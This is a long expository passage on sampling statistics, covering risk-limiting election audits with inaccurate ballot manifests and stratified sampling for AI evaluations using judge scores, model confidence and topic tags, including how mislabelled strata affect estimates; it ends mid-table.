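Fuller, Harrison and Russell's *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* gives a small example. One batch has 49 ballots, all for Alice, and another has 51, all for Bob, so Bob wins by 2% of the ballots. Suppose the manifest swaps the two sizes. Auditors who choose a batch with probability proportional to its listed size, then draw a random ballot from it, will get an Alice ballot 51% of the time. Larger samples will make them more confident that Alice won by 2%.

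If they look for numbered positions instead, 51 of the 100 numbers lead to Alice's batch, but two of these positions are empty and count as votes for Bob. The other 49 numbers lead to real ballots for Bob. The count is therefore 49 for Alice and 51 for Bob, which is correct.

Errors about as large as the margin can thus void an audit's guarantee. If the wrong sizes shift a share d of the selection probability from some batches to others, the apparent margin can change by up to 2d. In the example, d is 2%, and the margin moves by the full 4 points because each batch voted entirely one way. Real batches are more mixed but still differ a lot. In Connecticut's 2024 presidential election, 26% of batches had a margin 30% away from the statewide figure. If the size errors were unrelated to how people voted, they would mostly cancel out, but auditors cannot assume that.

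Comparison audits have a different weakness, because auditors draw from the list of cast vote records. If the system lists only 47 of Bob's 51 ballots, Alice appears to lead by 49 to 47, and every record matches its ballot. Overstating a batch's size doesn't help a cheat, because auditors will draw the extra records and fail to find the ballots.

Fuller and colleagues propose reversing the procedure, so that auditors draw a physical ballot first and then look up its record by a number printed on it. This suits machines that drop ballots into a bin in random order, where finding a particular ballot would mean searching the batch. It has the opposite weakness, however, because auditors never draw an invented record that has no ballot. The system could add four false votes for Alice, giving her a lead of 53 to 51, and every ballot the auditors drew would still match its record. Auditors therefore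 also need to check the batch sizes and whether several ballots carry the same number.

### Testing the machines' counts

The safest way to get the batch sizes is to count every ballot by hand, but in a large state this can take far longer than the audit itself. The machines have already counted the ballots, usually accurately, but auditors cannot trust those counts without checking them. Fuller and colleagues check them against rougher counts that do not depend on software.

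Officials first estimate the size of every batch, for example by weighing it. In the modeled version, this estimate must be within about 4.9% of the truth, and the machine's count must be within 4.9% of the estimate. Since 1.049 × 1.049 is about 1.10, a machine count that passes can be wrong by at most about 10%.

A 10% error is still too large for most contests, so the auditors also draw some batches in proportion to the machine's counts and count them by hand. Each hand count has to match the machine's count much more closely, and for a batch of 100 it has to match exactly. If any batch fails, the audit cannot confirm the result with these counts.

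For California at a 3% margin, the test requires counting about 21,000 ballots, or about 23 batches of 900. If bad batches held 20% of the ballots, 23 draws would miss them all only 0.6% of the time (0.8²³). Because the rough check has already limited each batch's error to 10%, errors in those batches could affect only about 2% of all ballots. Neither check would be enough alone, but together they can keep the error smaller than a 3% margin.

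The audit then has to allow for errors that might remain, so it uses a smaller margin than the reported one and reserves part of the risk limit for the chance that the test missed something. Both changes increase the sample sizes in the table. The figures are for California's 16.1 million ballots at a 3% margin and a 5% risk limit, and the hours are calculated from the times that Fuller and colleagues assume for each task.

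| Audit | Ballots counted for the manifest | Ballots sampled | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, full hand-counted manifest | 16.1 million | 263 | 13,950 |
| Comparison, tested machine counts | 21,000 | 836 | 32 |
| Polling, full hand-counted manifest | 16.1 million | 10,000 | 14,100 |
| Polling, tested machine counts | 189,000 | 22,000 | 530 |

They report savings of about 438-fold for comparison audits and 27-fold for polling audits. Polling audits save less because their samples are already large and because they depend on the selection probabilities of all the ballots, so more batches need checking. For comparison audits, the saving falls to 41-fold at a margin of 0.5%.

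The model assumes 3.11 seconds to unpack and count a ballot, 35 seconds to retrieve a sampled one and 25 seconds to read one contest on it. The counting speed is within the range from a Connecticut pilot. Counting in Rhode Island's pilot was about four times as fast but relied on software.

The 438-fold figure is probably too optimistic, because the 32 hours include only counting 21,000 ballots (18 hours) and checking the 836 sampled ones (14 hours), not making the rough estimates. California would have about 18,000 batches of 900 ballots, and if weighing each batch took five minutes, that would add about 1,500 hours. The saving would then still be about ninefold for comparison audits and sevenfold for polling audits. The baseline also assumes that officials must handle every ballot again to make a manifest, but they could count postal ballots when they open the envelopes.

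For a comparison audit, the solution may take even less work. The auditors draw from the whole list of records, so they only need assurance that the list is not too short. If officials can establish, for example from voter check-ins, that there were no more ballots than the machines recorded, the sample stays at 263 and no batch needs counting. How the ballots are distributed among the boxes does not matter, as long as auditors can find the ones they draw or score them as missing.

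### A wrong list and a wrong division of the list

The records in this section can be wrong about what exists or about which group it belongs to. An error about what exists distorts the chances of selection. A card missing from the list has no chance of being drawn, and a card in a box whose listed size is too high can have too great a chance. Since the auditors don't know the real chances, they can't use weights to correct for them.

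An error in how a complete list is divided is much less harmful. Suppose that all 100 ballots in the example are individually listed, but two of Bob's have the label of Alice's batch. The groups then have 51 and 49 ballots, the same numbers as in the faulty manifest. This time, however, the numbers are correct counts of the ballots with each label. The first group has 49 votes for Alice and two for Bob, and the second has 49 for Bob. Simple random samples from the two groups, weighted by 0.51 and 0.49, give Alice an average of

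0.51 × (49/51) + 0.49 × 0 = 0.49

which is her true share. The two wrong labels make the first group slightly mixed, so the estimate is a little less precise than with perfect labels, but it is not biased.

The same wrong label can cause either kind of error, depending on how people use it. When auditors use card-style data to exclude cards, a card whose record wrongly omits the contest is missing from the list, and they need the upper bound and the phantoms to protect the result. If they use the data only to form strata and sample from both strata, the card still has a known chance of selection.

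An AI evaluation usually has a complete list of responses, because they are all in a file, and the team can count exactly how many have each tag. If the team uses a model's topic tags to divide the whole list into strata, the only risk is that some responses are put in the wrong stratum. But if it wants the error rate on medical questions and samples only the responses tagged as medical, it misses the medical questions without that tag and has no equivalent of a pollbook for counting them.

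## Forming strata for an AI evaluation

Any division of a complete list of responses into strata allows an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but some divisions require far fewer labels than others. The table lists the usual sources of strata, what each one requires and when it becomes available.

| Source of strata | Extra cost | Available | Reusable for another tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
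| Topics or difficulty levels supplied with the dataset | None | Before the tested model runs | Yes |
| Topic or difficulty tags from a model | About one model call per item | Before the tested model runs | Yes |
| Clusters of item text | Converting each text into numbers, which is very cheap | Before the tested model runs | Yes |
| The tested model's own confidence | A few extra words per answer, or a second call | Usually with the answers | No |
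| Judge scores from another model | One or two calls per response | After the answers | No |

The last two need new work for every model the team tests. They are usually worth the effort if the team wants a single overall rate, because they come closest to predicting the outcome.

### Why predicted outcomes should beat subject headings

Suppose half of the questions in a pool are about law and half are about cooking. The tested model fails 70% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones in both subjects. Hard questions make up 60% of the law questions and 40% of the cooking questions, so the model fails 46% of law questions and 34% of cooking questions. The overall failure rate is 40%, and the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

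With proportional allocation, stratifying by subject removes 0.06² = 0.0036 of this variance, or 1.5%, while stratifying by difficulty removes 0.3² = 0.09, or 37.5%. Stratifying by both would remove no more than stratifying by difficulty alone, because the model fails hard law questions exactly as often as hard cooking questions.

Fogliato and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let q_i be the probability that item i has outcome 1, given everything the team knows about the item before buying a label. With large strata and proportional allocation, the variance within strata is on average

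Σ W_h × S_h² ≈ (1/N) × Σ q_i(1 − q_i) + Σ W_h × V_h

where V_h is the variance of the probabilities q_i within stratum h. The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the team has used all its information, and it is the same for every set of strata. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15. Only the second term depends on the strata, and it is zero if all the items in each stratum have the same q_i.

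The best strata therefore group items with similar predicted outcomes, whatever the items are about. The k-means method forms such groups by dividing items into a chosen number of groups so as to minimize the sum of squared distances between the items and their group averages. Fogliato and colleagues show that the k-means solution for the probabilities q_i gives the lowest expected variance under proportional allocation.

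Nobody knows q_i exactly, so a team has to use a substitute such as a judge score. A score that is too high for every response can still form good strata, because proportional allocation uses the score only to group the responses. The score causes problems when it is the same for responses with very different chances of failing, as might happen if a judge scores legal answers too high but not cooking answers. The subject then carries information about failure that the score lacks, so the team should stratify by both subject and score. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, make a similar point about judges that overrate a model in one domain and underrate it in another.

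### Topics, difficulty levels and clusters

Difficulty levels supplied with a dataset require no extra work, but they may be only weakly related to a model's accuracy. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators had rated easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones. Even for that model, stratifying by these levels would reduce the number of labels needed by less than 3%.

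*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) offers the explanation that such levels mainly reflect what people find difficult. If earlier models have answered the same questions, their results may be a better guide. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can use those results to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability.

When a dataset has no useful labels, a model can add them. Recent measurements suggest models are reasonably good at tagging topics. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people and a model sorted 100 requests for advice into seven broad topics. The two people agreed on 76% of the requests. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 between the people and about 0.61 between the model and a person. With 25 narrower topics, the people agreed on 73%, while the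 model agreed with one of them on 58% and with the other on 60%.

Other studies find a similar level of accuracy. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify messages in conversations about health, and a human annotator judged 84% of its labels correct. In *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), people and a model labelled what students were doing in their messages to a chatbot. On new messages, people agreed with the model as well as they agreed with each other when the categories were broad (kappa was 0.58 in both cases). For narrower categories, kappa was 0.54 between people and 0.49 between people and the model. Since people also disagreed with each other, some of the disagreement comes from the categories themselves, and a better model would not remove it.

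Difficulty is much harder to tag. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o gave the right difficulty level, out of three, to only 37.75% of 1,825 programming problems. It labelled 321 of the 385 hard problems as easy and only 21 as hard. A much simpler program trained on examples was right 86% of the time.

Models newer than GPT-4o do not necessarily do better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' tags with the measured difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 did best among the large models, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large errors more than small ones) of 0.578. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Nearly every question may be easy for a more capable model, which would make it a poor judge of what people find hard.

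The relevant difficulty in an evaluation is how hard a question is for the tested model, and a difficulty tag can predict the model's failures even when it disagrees with human test results. The most promising tags describe what a question demands instead of giving it one overall level. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o's ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on.

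The team can turn these 18 ratings into a predicted probability of success by fitting a formula to the tested model's results on other rated items. On items similar to those used for fitting, such formulas separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, which included fine-tuned language models. On new kinds of task, they did substantially better than the best alternative.

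Stratifying by a single scale saves fewer labels. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered about 62% of 3,785 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science, but fewer than 40% of the 699 at the highest level. Putting those 699 in their own stratum would save about 5% of the labels. Dividing the rest by level would presumably save more.

Clustering by text needs no list of categories. An embedding model converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and questions with similar numbers go into the same group. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that grouping questions by good embeddings recovers school subjects such as biology and physics fairly well, and that grouping them by the similarity of models' predictions recovers the subjects even better.

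In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) used clusters to evaluate search systems. They had a language model extract the main concepts from each document in a collection, then grouped related concepts into clusters. One medical collection produced 326 clusters, but its standard test has only 323 queries. A team using that test could not draw even one query from each cluster, so it would have to merge clusters before using them as strata.

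The clusters did reveal gaps in the query pool. Of the 326 clusters, 26 held 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries, and the search systems tended to do worse on poorly covered topics. Filling these gaps requires new queries, because better sampling from the existing 323 cannot add what is missing. Klearman and colleagues also want strata that do not depend on the system under test, so that no system gets an advantage. That is a good reason to use topics when reporting results by topic or deciding what belongs in a pool. It matters less when estimating one overall rate, because weighting each stratum by its size keeps the estimate fair even if every system has its own strata.

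### What the vision experiments showed

In 2024, Fogliato and colleagues compared three ways of forming strata to evaluate an image classifier on 34 tasks. The first grouped similar images into clusters, and the second used the classifier's confidence in the label it had chosen. The third used a larger and generally more accurate classifier to estimate the probability that this label was right, much as a judge model does for text.

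The roughly tenfold gain mentioned earlier was on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Fogliato and colleagues report a fivefold gain on Stanford Cars and none on DMLab Frames, a set of images from a simulated environment. The detailed results in their appendix are less dramatic. The table shows the variance ratios for those datasets and the median over all 34.

| Strata and allocation | CIFAR-10 | Stanford Cars | DMLab Frames | Median of 34 |
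|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image clusters, proportional | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Classifier's own confidence, proportional | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Larger classifier's scores, proportional | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Larger classifier's adjusted scores, Neyman | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.54 |

By these figures, the best design needs about a fifth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, not a tenth. That design is also hard to copy because Fogliato and colleagues adjusted the scores using the true outcomes of half of each dataset, and a team with that many labels would have little need to sample. The design in the third row needs no labels in advance, so its results are a better guide to what to expect in a new evaluation.

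The order of the rows agrees with the theory. All three sets of strata come from the same images, but a cluster of similar images can contain both easy and hard ones. Clusters did well on a few datasets, notably the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the ratio was 0.47, but using the larger classifier's scores lowered it to 0.18.

The datasets differed because the scores were not equally informative. On Stanford Cars, the classifier made few mistakes when its predicted chance of being right was high, so the top strata were nearly uniform. On DMLab Frames, the scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped, so each stratum contained a similar mixture of the two.

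Gains also tended to be larger on tasks where the classifier was more accurate. Accuracy rates of 20% and 80% give the same variance, but a classifier that is right 20% of the time may be guessing much of the time, and no score can predict which guesses will be right. On 11 of the 34 datasets, even the larger classifier's scores lowered the variance by 7% or less.

### The tested model's confidence

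Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, which takes almost no extra compute. AUROC is the usual measure of how well such a score separates correct from incorrect answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

If half of the answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width, very fine strata with proportional allocation would save roughly 3% of the labels at an AUROC of 0.6, 12% at 0.7, 27% at 0.8 and 49% at 0.9. Many published AUROCs that seem respectable are therefore too low to save many labels.

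Recent measurements cover almost the whole range. On 99 general-knowledge questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet. The DeepSeek model answered 90.9% correctly, so its per-question scores had a variance of 0.083. The average squared difference between its confidence and the outcome was 0.042, so fine strata would remove about half the variance. But this estimate depends on only nine wrong answers.

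The way a team asks for confidence can matter as much as the choice of model. One common method, asking the model in a separate step whether its answer is correct, worked well on the general-knowledge questions, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.96. On questions about tables of data, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for three models using this method. Gemini's AUROC on those questions was 0.51 with the separate step and 0.81 when it stated its confidence directly. By the rough conversion, the stated confidence would save more than a quarter of the labels, and the separate step would save none.

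In some tasks, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could identify a writer's age from the text. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.119, so a linear relationship with confidence explains only 1.4% of the variance in correctness. Three other models were more confident when they were wrong.

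A negative correlation is as useful for forming strata as a positive one of the same strength, since the strata still have different failure rates. A nearly constant score is less useful because it barely distinguishes one item from another. DeepSeek V4's confidence, for example, averaged 88 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5. Average confidence also varied a lot between models, so a team that tests several models should form separate strata for each.

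Overconfidence need not change strata based on a model's estimates of its own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and all the models were overconfident. If a model adds 20 points to every estimate, the tasks stay in the same order, so strata that hold equal numbers of tasks stay the same.

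### Judge scores for language models

An October 2026 study of judge scores by Liu and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on text. They used two open-weight judges, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, to score the preference pools AlpacaFarm, Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3. For AttributedQA, they used scores from AutoAIS, an existing automatic checker of cited evidence.

They sorted the responses by score and cut the list into ten bins with equal numbers of responses. Where a pool had natural groups, such as the four task types in HelpSteer3 or the competing model families in Chatbot Arena, they made ten bins within each group. They then allocated the labels proportionally. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from the natural groups without score bins.

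The table gives the mean squared error without score bins divided by the mean squared error with them. Both estimates are unbiased, so this is a ratio of variances, and a value above 1 means the bins reduced the variance. The Chatbot Arena contrast is GPT-4-family models' average preference score against one group of competitors minus their average score against another.

| Pool and target | Labels | Mistral | Qwen |
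|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 162 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Chatbot Arena, average | 717 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Chatbot Arena, contrast | 311 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| HelpSteer3 | 504 | 1.42 | 1.62 |

On the preference tasks, the ratio therefore ranges from 1.07 to 1.62, so score bins reduce the variance by 7% to 38%. Qwen's scores helped more than Mistral's on every target. For the 19 systems in AttributedQA, with 250 labels each, the ratio ranges from 1.48 to 2.96, a reduction of 32% to 66%.

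For HelpSteer3, these gains are on top of those from stratifying by subject, because the comparison sample was already divided into code, general, multilingual and STEM tasks. The judge scores clearly contained a lot of information that the task types did not.

Part of the difference between pools probably comes from the human labels. AttributedQA records the majority view of five raters on whether evidence supports an answer, which is a fairly definite question. Preferences are more a matter of taste, so even an excellent judge could not predict every vote. The HelpSteer3 release excludes items with high disagreement, which may have made the remaining preferences easier to predict. A team with noisier labels might save less than the HelpSteer3 figures suggest.

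Fisch and colleagues also formed ten strata from judge scores. In one experiment they estimated how often a system's summaries were faithful to the original document. With 300 human ratings, their method gave an interval about as narrow as an ordinary sample of 600 would give. Some of that saving came from using the judge scores to correct the estimate and allocate the ratings, rather than from the strata themselves.

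Scoring a pool can be quick. Mistral judged all the pairs in AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, in both orders, in about 31 minutes of GPU time, but Qwen took 48.5 hours to judge Chatbot Arena on an Apple M2 computer, counting the time for each request separately. If a team has to pay for new scores, it should subtract the cost from its label budget before comparing designs. A 7% reduction in variance may not justify an expensive judge.

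### How many strata to use

Using more strata can group items with closer scores, but the added benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the true failure probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the judge predicts them perfectly. The outcomes then have a variance of 1/4 and the probabilities have a variance of 1/12, so stratifying can save at most a third of the labels. With H equal bins, the variance of the probabilities within each bin is 1/(12H²), so the bins achieve a fraction 1 − 1/H² of the possible saving. Two bins save 25% of the labels, five save 32% and ten save 33%.

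Liu and colleagues' results with small samples follow much the same pattern. The table gives the ratio of the variance with score bins to the variance without them, using labels for 5% of each pool. For HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, the table lists the number of bins per natural group.

| Pool and judge | Labels | 2 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen | 32 | 0.841 | 0.736 | 0.725 |
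| Chatbot Arena average, Qwen | 143 | 0.907 | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 100 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.730 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen | 100 | 0.697 | 0.623 | 0.640 |
| AttributedQA, median of 19 systems | 50 | 0.557 | 0.471 | 0.456 |

Increasing the number of bins from two to five helped in every case. Increasing it to ten made little further difference. Ten bins were slightly better than five for all 19 AttributedQA systems, but worse for HelpSteer3 with both judges.

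The cause is probably the four task groups. Ten bins in each make 40 strata, and Liu and colleagues required at least two labels per stratum. With 100 labels, 30 of the strata got exactly two, leaving 40 labels for the other ten. The minimum and the rounding to whole numbers moved the sample away from proportional allocation, and the finer bins did not help enough to make up for it. Five bins make only 20 strata, so the allocation can be closer to proportional.

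Estimating the variance within a stratum takes at least two labels, so dividing each of the four groups into ten bins would require at least 80. A team with only 50 labels could not use that design. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten bins, and fewer for small budgets. Fogliato and colleagues recommend as many strata as possible, which is reasonable when labels are plentiful but poor advice for a sample of 100 from a pool that already has several groups.

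Where to put the boundaries matters less. Fisch and colleagues divided continuous scores into equal-sized strata, as Liu and colleagues did, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does the same with a judge's confidence. Equal sizes guarantee that no stratum is tiny. But if a judge gives 70% of responses a score above 0.98, seven of ten equal-sized strata will separate almost identical scores. The k-means method would put most of those responses together and use the other strata for the scores that vary. It can also create very small strata. A stratum with 1% of the pool would get only one label in a sample of 100, so the team would have to merge it with its neighbour.

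## What wrong tags do to the estimate and to the saving

A model that tags thousands of questions will put some in the wrong stratum. The estimate of the overall rate stays unbiased however many tags are wrong, but the saving usually shrinks. Wrong tags do more harm to the rates for single topics, and a team can seriously distort its estimates by correcting the tags at the wrong time.

### Why the overall rate stays unbiased

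Suppose every item in a pool of N items has exactly one tag, and the team settles the tags before it samples. Let N_g be the number of items with tag g, and Y_g the number of those that have outcome 1. The team draws a simple random sample of n_g items (at least one) from each tagged stratum, finds the sample rate p̂_g, and weights it by the stratum's tagged size:

p̂ = Σ (N_g/N) × p̂_g

A simple random sample is right on average about the group it came from, whatever that group happens to contain. So p̂_g averages Y_g/N_g over all the samples the team could have drawn, and the whole estimate averages

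Σ (N_g/N) × (Y_g/N_g) = (1/N) × Σ Y_g = p

The stratum sizes cancel. Because each item has exactly one tag, the Y_g add up to the total number of items with outcome 1, whether or not the tags match the true topics. A medical question in the cooking stratum still has a known chance of selection, n_g/N_g, and if it is selected, a person judges its actual outcome. By contrast, a ballot card's chance of selection is not known when the listed size of its batch is wrong.

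Liu and colleagues give the same argument for strata formed from judge scores. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, a NASA guide to measuring land use from satellite maps, says more simply that any strata will do if they cover everything and do not overlap. The proof holds even if the tagger makes more mistakes on the questions that the tested model fails, because it does not require the tagging errors to be unrelated to the outcomes.

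The proof does require one fixed set of tags. A language model can tag the same item differently on two runs, so the team should save the tags from one run and use them both to draw the sample and to count the items in each stratum.

### How much of the saving remains

The variance formula from the original coding example still applies, with the failure rates of the tagged strata in place of those of the true strata. Under proportional allocation, the saving is the variance between the tagged strata, so it depends only on whether items with different tags fail at different rates. A tagger that swapped the "easy" and "hard" tags would mislabel 70% of the coding tasks, but the team would save exactly as many labels as with perfect tags.

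Most mistakes do make the strata more alike. In a simple model of this, the tagger gives the correct tag to a fraction 1 − e of the items. For the remaining fraction e it picks a tag at random, with probabilities equal to the stratum shares W_h. Each tagged stratum then keeps its old share of the pool, but a fraction e of it is a random cross-section of all the items. Its failure rate becomes

q_h = (1 − e) × p_h + e × p

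Every stratum's distance from the overall rate p has shrunk by the factor 1 − e. The variance between strata uses the squares of these distances, so

Σ W_h × (q_h − p)² = (1 − e)² × Σ W_h × (p_h − p)²

and the saving shrinks by (1 − e)². With e = 0.2, the easy, medium and hard strata have failure rates of 9.5%, 29.5% and 69.5% instead of 5%, 30% and 80%. The variance between them falls from 0.0806 to 0.0516, and the team needs about 1,419 labels instead of 1,140. Only 12% of the tags are wrong, because 38% of the random picks happen to be correct.

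| Fraction of tags redrawn, e | Tags that are wrong | Labels needed | Saving over simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,140 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1,288 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1,419 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1,721 | 10% |
| 1 | 62% | 1,915 | 0% |

The saving falls faster than the accuracy of the tags. With 12% of the tags wrong, more than a third of it has gone.

In this model, 1 − e equals Cohen's kappa between the tags and the truth, and the tags keep a fraction of the saving equal to kappa squared. In the study of requests for advice described earlier, kappa between the model and a person was about 0.61 for the broad topics, which is fairly good agreement by the usual standards. If the person was always right and the model's errors were random, the model's tags would keep only 0.61², or 37%, of the saving from perfect tags. With the same kappa, the coding example would need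 about 1,627 labels.

The team does not need to know how many tags are wrong to report a valid interval. It estimates the variance from the outcomes within the tagged strata, so poor tags widen the interval.

### Which mistakes cost the most

Real taggers do not make errors at random, and the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. In every row of the next table except the first, 6% of the coding tasks have a wrong tag. The table shows how many labels are needed under proportional allocation for the same margin of 2 percentage points as before.

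| Wrong tags | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,140 |
| Easy and medium tasks swapped | 1,174 |
| Tags picked at random | 1,283 |
| Easy and hard tasks swapped | 1,431 |
| Failed hard tasks tagged easy | 1,572 |
| Failed easy and medium tasks tagged hard | 775 |

Swapping the tags of easy and medium tasks reduces the saving only a little because their failure rates are fairly close. Swapping the tags of easy and hard tasks reduces it by nearly nine times as much.

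In the last two rows the errors depend on the outcome. This can easily happen if the tagger reads the tested model's answer along with the task. It might tag tasks with short, confident answers as easy. Some hard tasks that the model got confidently wrong then end up in the easy stratum, which becomes a mixture of passes and failures. Or it might tag a task as hard because the answer is muddled. Such a tag correctly predicts failure even though it gets the task's difficulty wrong, and the team needs about a third fewer labels than with perfect difficulty tags.

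Under proportional allocation with large strata, no pattern of errors can make the design worse than simple random sampling, because the variance between strata cannot be negative. This guarantee does not hold under unequal allocation. Liu and colleagues tested the worst case directly by shuffling the scores, as mentioned earlier, within each natural group before forming the bins. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of dataset, target and judge. On average, the variance with these useless bins was between 0.9991 and 1.0014 times the variance without them. They also gave every item the same score and assigned items to bins at random, which produced ratios from 0.9991 to 1.0007. The savings from the real scores must therefore come from the information in them and not from having more strata.

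Forest surveys provide evidence on strata that a classifier assigned with some errors. McRoberts, Vibrans and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for evaluating the utilities of local and global maps*, estimated how much of a region in southern Brazil was forest, using 255 plots visited on the ground and several satellite maps that labelled every point as forest or not forest. They used each map in turn to define two strata and applied the stratum weights after sampling.

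If forest covers half of a region and a map is right with probability a everywhere, the two strata have forest rates of a and 1 − a. The saving is the square of the gap between these rates, (2a − 1)², by the rule for two equal strata. This formula predicts a saving of 41% for a map that is 82% accurate and 25% for one that is 75% accurate. The map with 82% accuracy reduced the variance by 40%, and two maps with 75% accuracy reduced it by 21% and 22%.

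The least accurate version of a global map was right at only 62% of the plots. The formula predicts a saving of 6% at that accuracy, but the map achieved 11%. Its errors were mostly open land labelled as forest. It showed forest on 78% of the region, which was far too much, but it was usually right where it showed open land. With only 255 plots, all these figures are rough, but they follow the formula surprisingly well.

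### Moving items after the sample is drawn

People who judge outcomes will notice wrong tags. Moving those items to the correct stratum can ruin the estimate, even though it seems like an improvement.

Suppose stratum A has 9,000 items and stratum B has 1,000, and the team samples 100 from each. Ten of the sampled A items prove to belong in B, and the tested model failed all ten. It passed the other 90 A items and failed 50 of the 100 B items. If everything stays in its original stratum, the estimate is

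0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%

If the team moves the ten items, A has 90 sampled items and no failures, and B has 110 and 60 failures. The estimate drops to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (60/110), or about 5.5%. Changing the stratum sizes to 8,990 and 1,010 to account for the ten items still gives about 5.5%.

This happens because each sampled item from A represents 90 items in the pool, while each one from B represents ten. The ten misplaced items are evidence that about 900 items in A belong in B and fail. Once moved to B, those ten represent only about nine items each, so the estimate loses more than 800 failures.

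A more careful team might infer that 10% of all A items belong in B, since 10% of the sampled ones do. It would move 900 items from A's count to B's, making the sizes 8,100 and 1,900. The estimate is now 0.19 × (60/110), or 10.4%, which is closer but still wrong because it gives every sampled item in the new stratum B the same weight. Ten of those items should count for 90 each, and the other 100 should count for ten each.

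The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced this problem in its annual study of corporate tax returns. It sampled about 85,000 returns from a population of more than 3.5 million corporations, using strata based mainly on total assets. Sampling rates ranged from 0.33% for small companies to 100% for the largest. Each year about 3.5% of the sampled returns turned out to be in the wrong stratum. More than three quarters of these errors came from confusing dollars with dollars and cents, which makes a company's assets look a hundred times too large or too small.

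Mulrow and Woodburn, in *An Investigation of Stratification Errors*, tested three ways of handling such returns. They built an artificial population of about 25,000 records that resembled the real one. They misfiled 3% of the records by adding two zeros to some companies' assets and removing two digits from others', then drew 100 stratified samples. The table gives the error in the average estimate of five national totals, calculated from the totals they report.

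| Total | Original strata and weights | Moved, with counts changed by the number moved | Moved, with the shift extended to unsampled returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 0.0% | +3.9% | +0.7% |
| Net income | +0.1% | +5.0% | −0.1% |
| Accounts receivable | −0.1% | +3.7% | +0.3% |
| Inventories | 0.0% | +7.5% | +0.8% |
| Taxes paid | 0.0% | +3.4% | +0.8% |

Leaving the returns in their original strata was almost exactly right for every total. Each return kept the weight it had when it was drawn, but the staff corrected the wrong asset figures, so an estimate of total assets used the true values.

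Moving the returns made the totals too high here, although it made the failure rate too low in the example above. Most of the misfiled records belonged to small companies that the extra zeros had put among large ones. When the sampled ones are moved out of a large-company stratum, the unsampled ones stay in its count, so the estimate treats them as large companies. The error in total assets reached almost 80% in some of the upper strata.

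Mulrow and Woodburn had worried about a warning in Cochran's textbook that stratified estimates are biased when the stratum weights are not known exactly. The warning doesn't apply to the original strata, because the IRS could count exactly how many returns it had put in each one, even if some were in the wrong stratum. Mulrow and Woodburn's results cover only bias, and they had not yet calculated how precise each method was. They expected the third method to be judged mainly on its precision.

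### Failure rates for single topics

Wrong tags cause bias when the tags define what the team is trying to measure. If a team reports the failure rate on questions tagged as medical, its estimate is unbiased for the questions with that tag, but some of those may not be medical, and some medical questions may be tagged as something else.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 questions in a pool have the medical tag, but only 800 of them are about medicine. Another 450 medical questions have other tags, perhaps because they describe symptoms in everyday language. The tested model fails 25% of the correctly tagged medical questions, 50% of the missed ones, and 10% of the non-medical questions with the medical tag. The true failure rate on medical questions is

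(800 × 0.25 + 450 × 0.50) / 1,250 = 34%

The team samples 200 questions with the medical tag and 200 from the other 9,000. Reviewers record each question's true topic and its outcome. In a typical sample, 160 of the 200 tagged questions would actually be medical, and the model would fail 40 of them. Ten of the 200 untagged questions would also be medical, and the model would fail five of those.

| Method | Estimated failure rate on medical questions |
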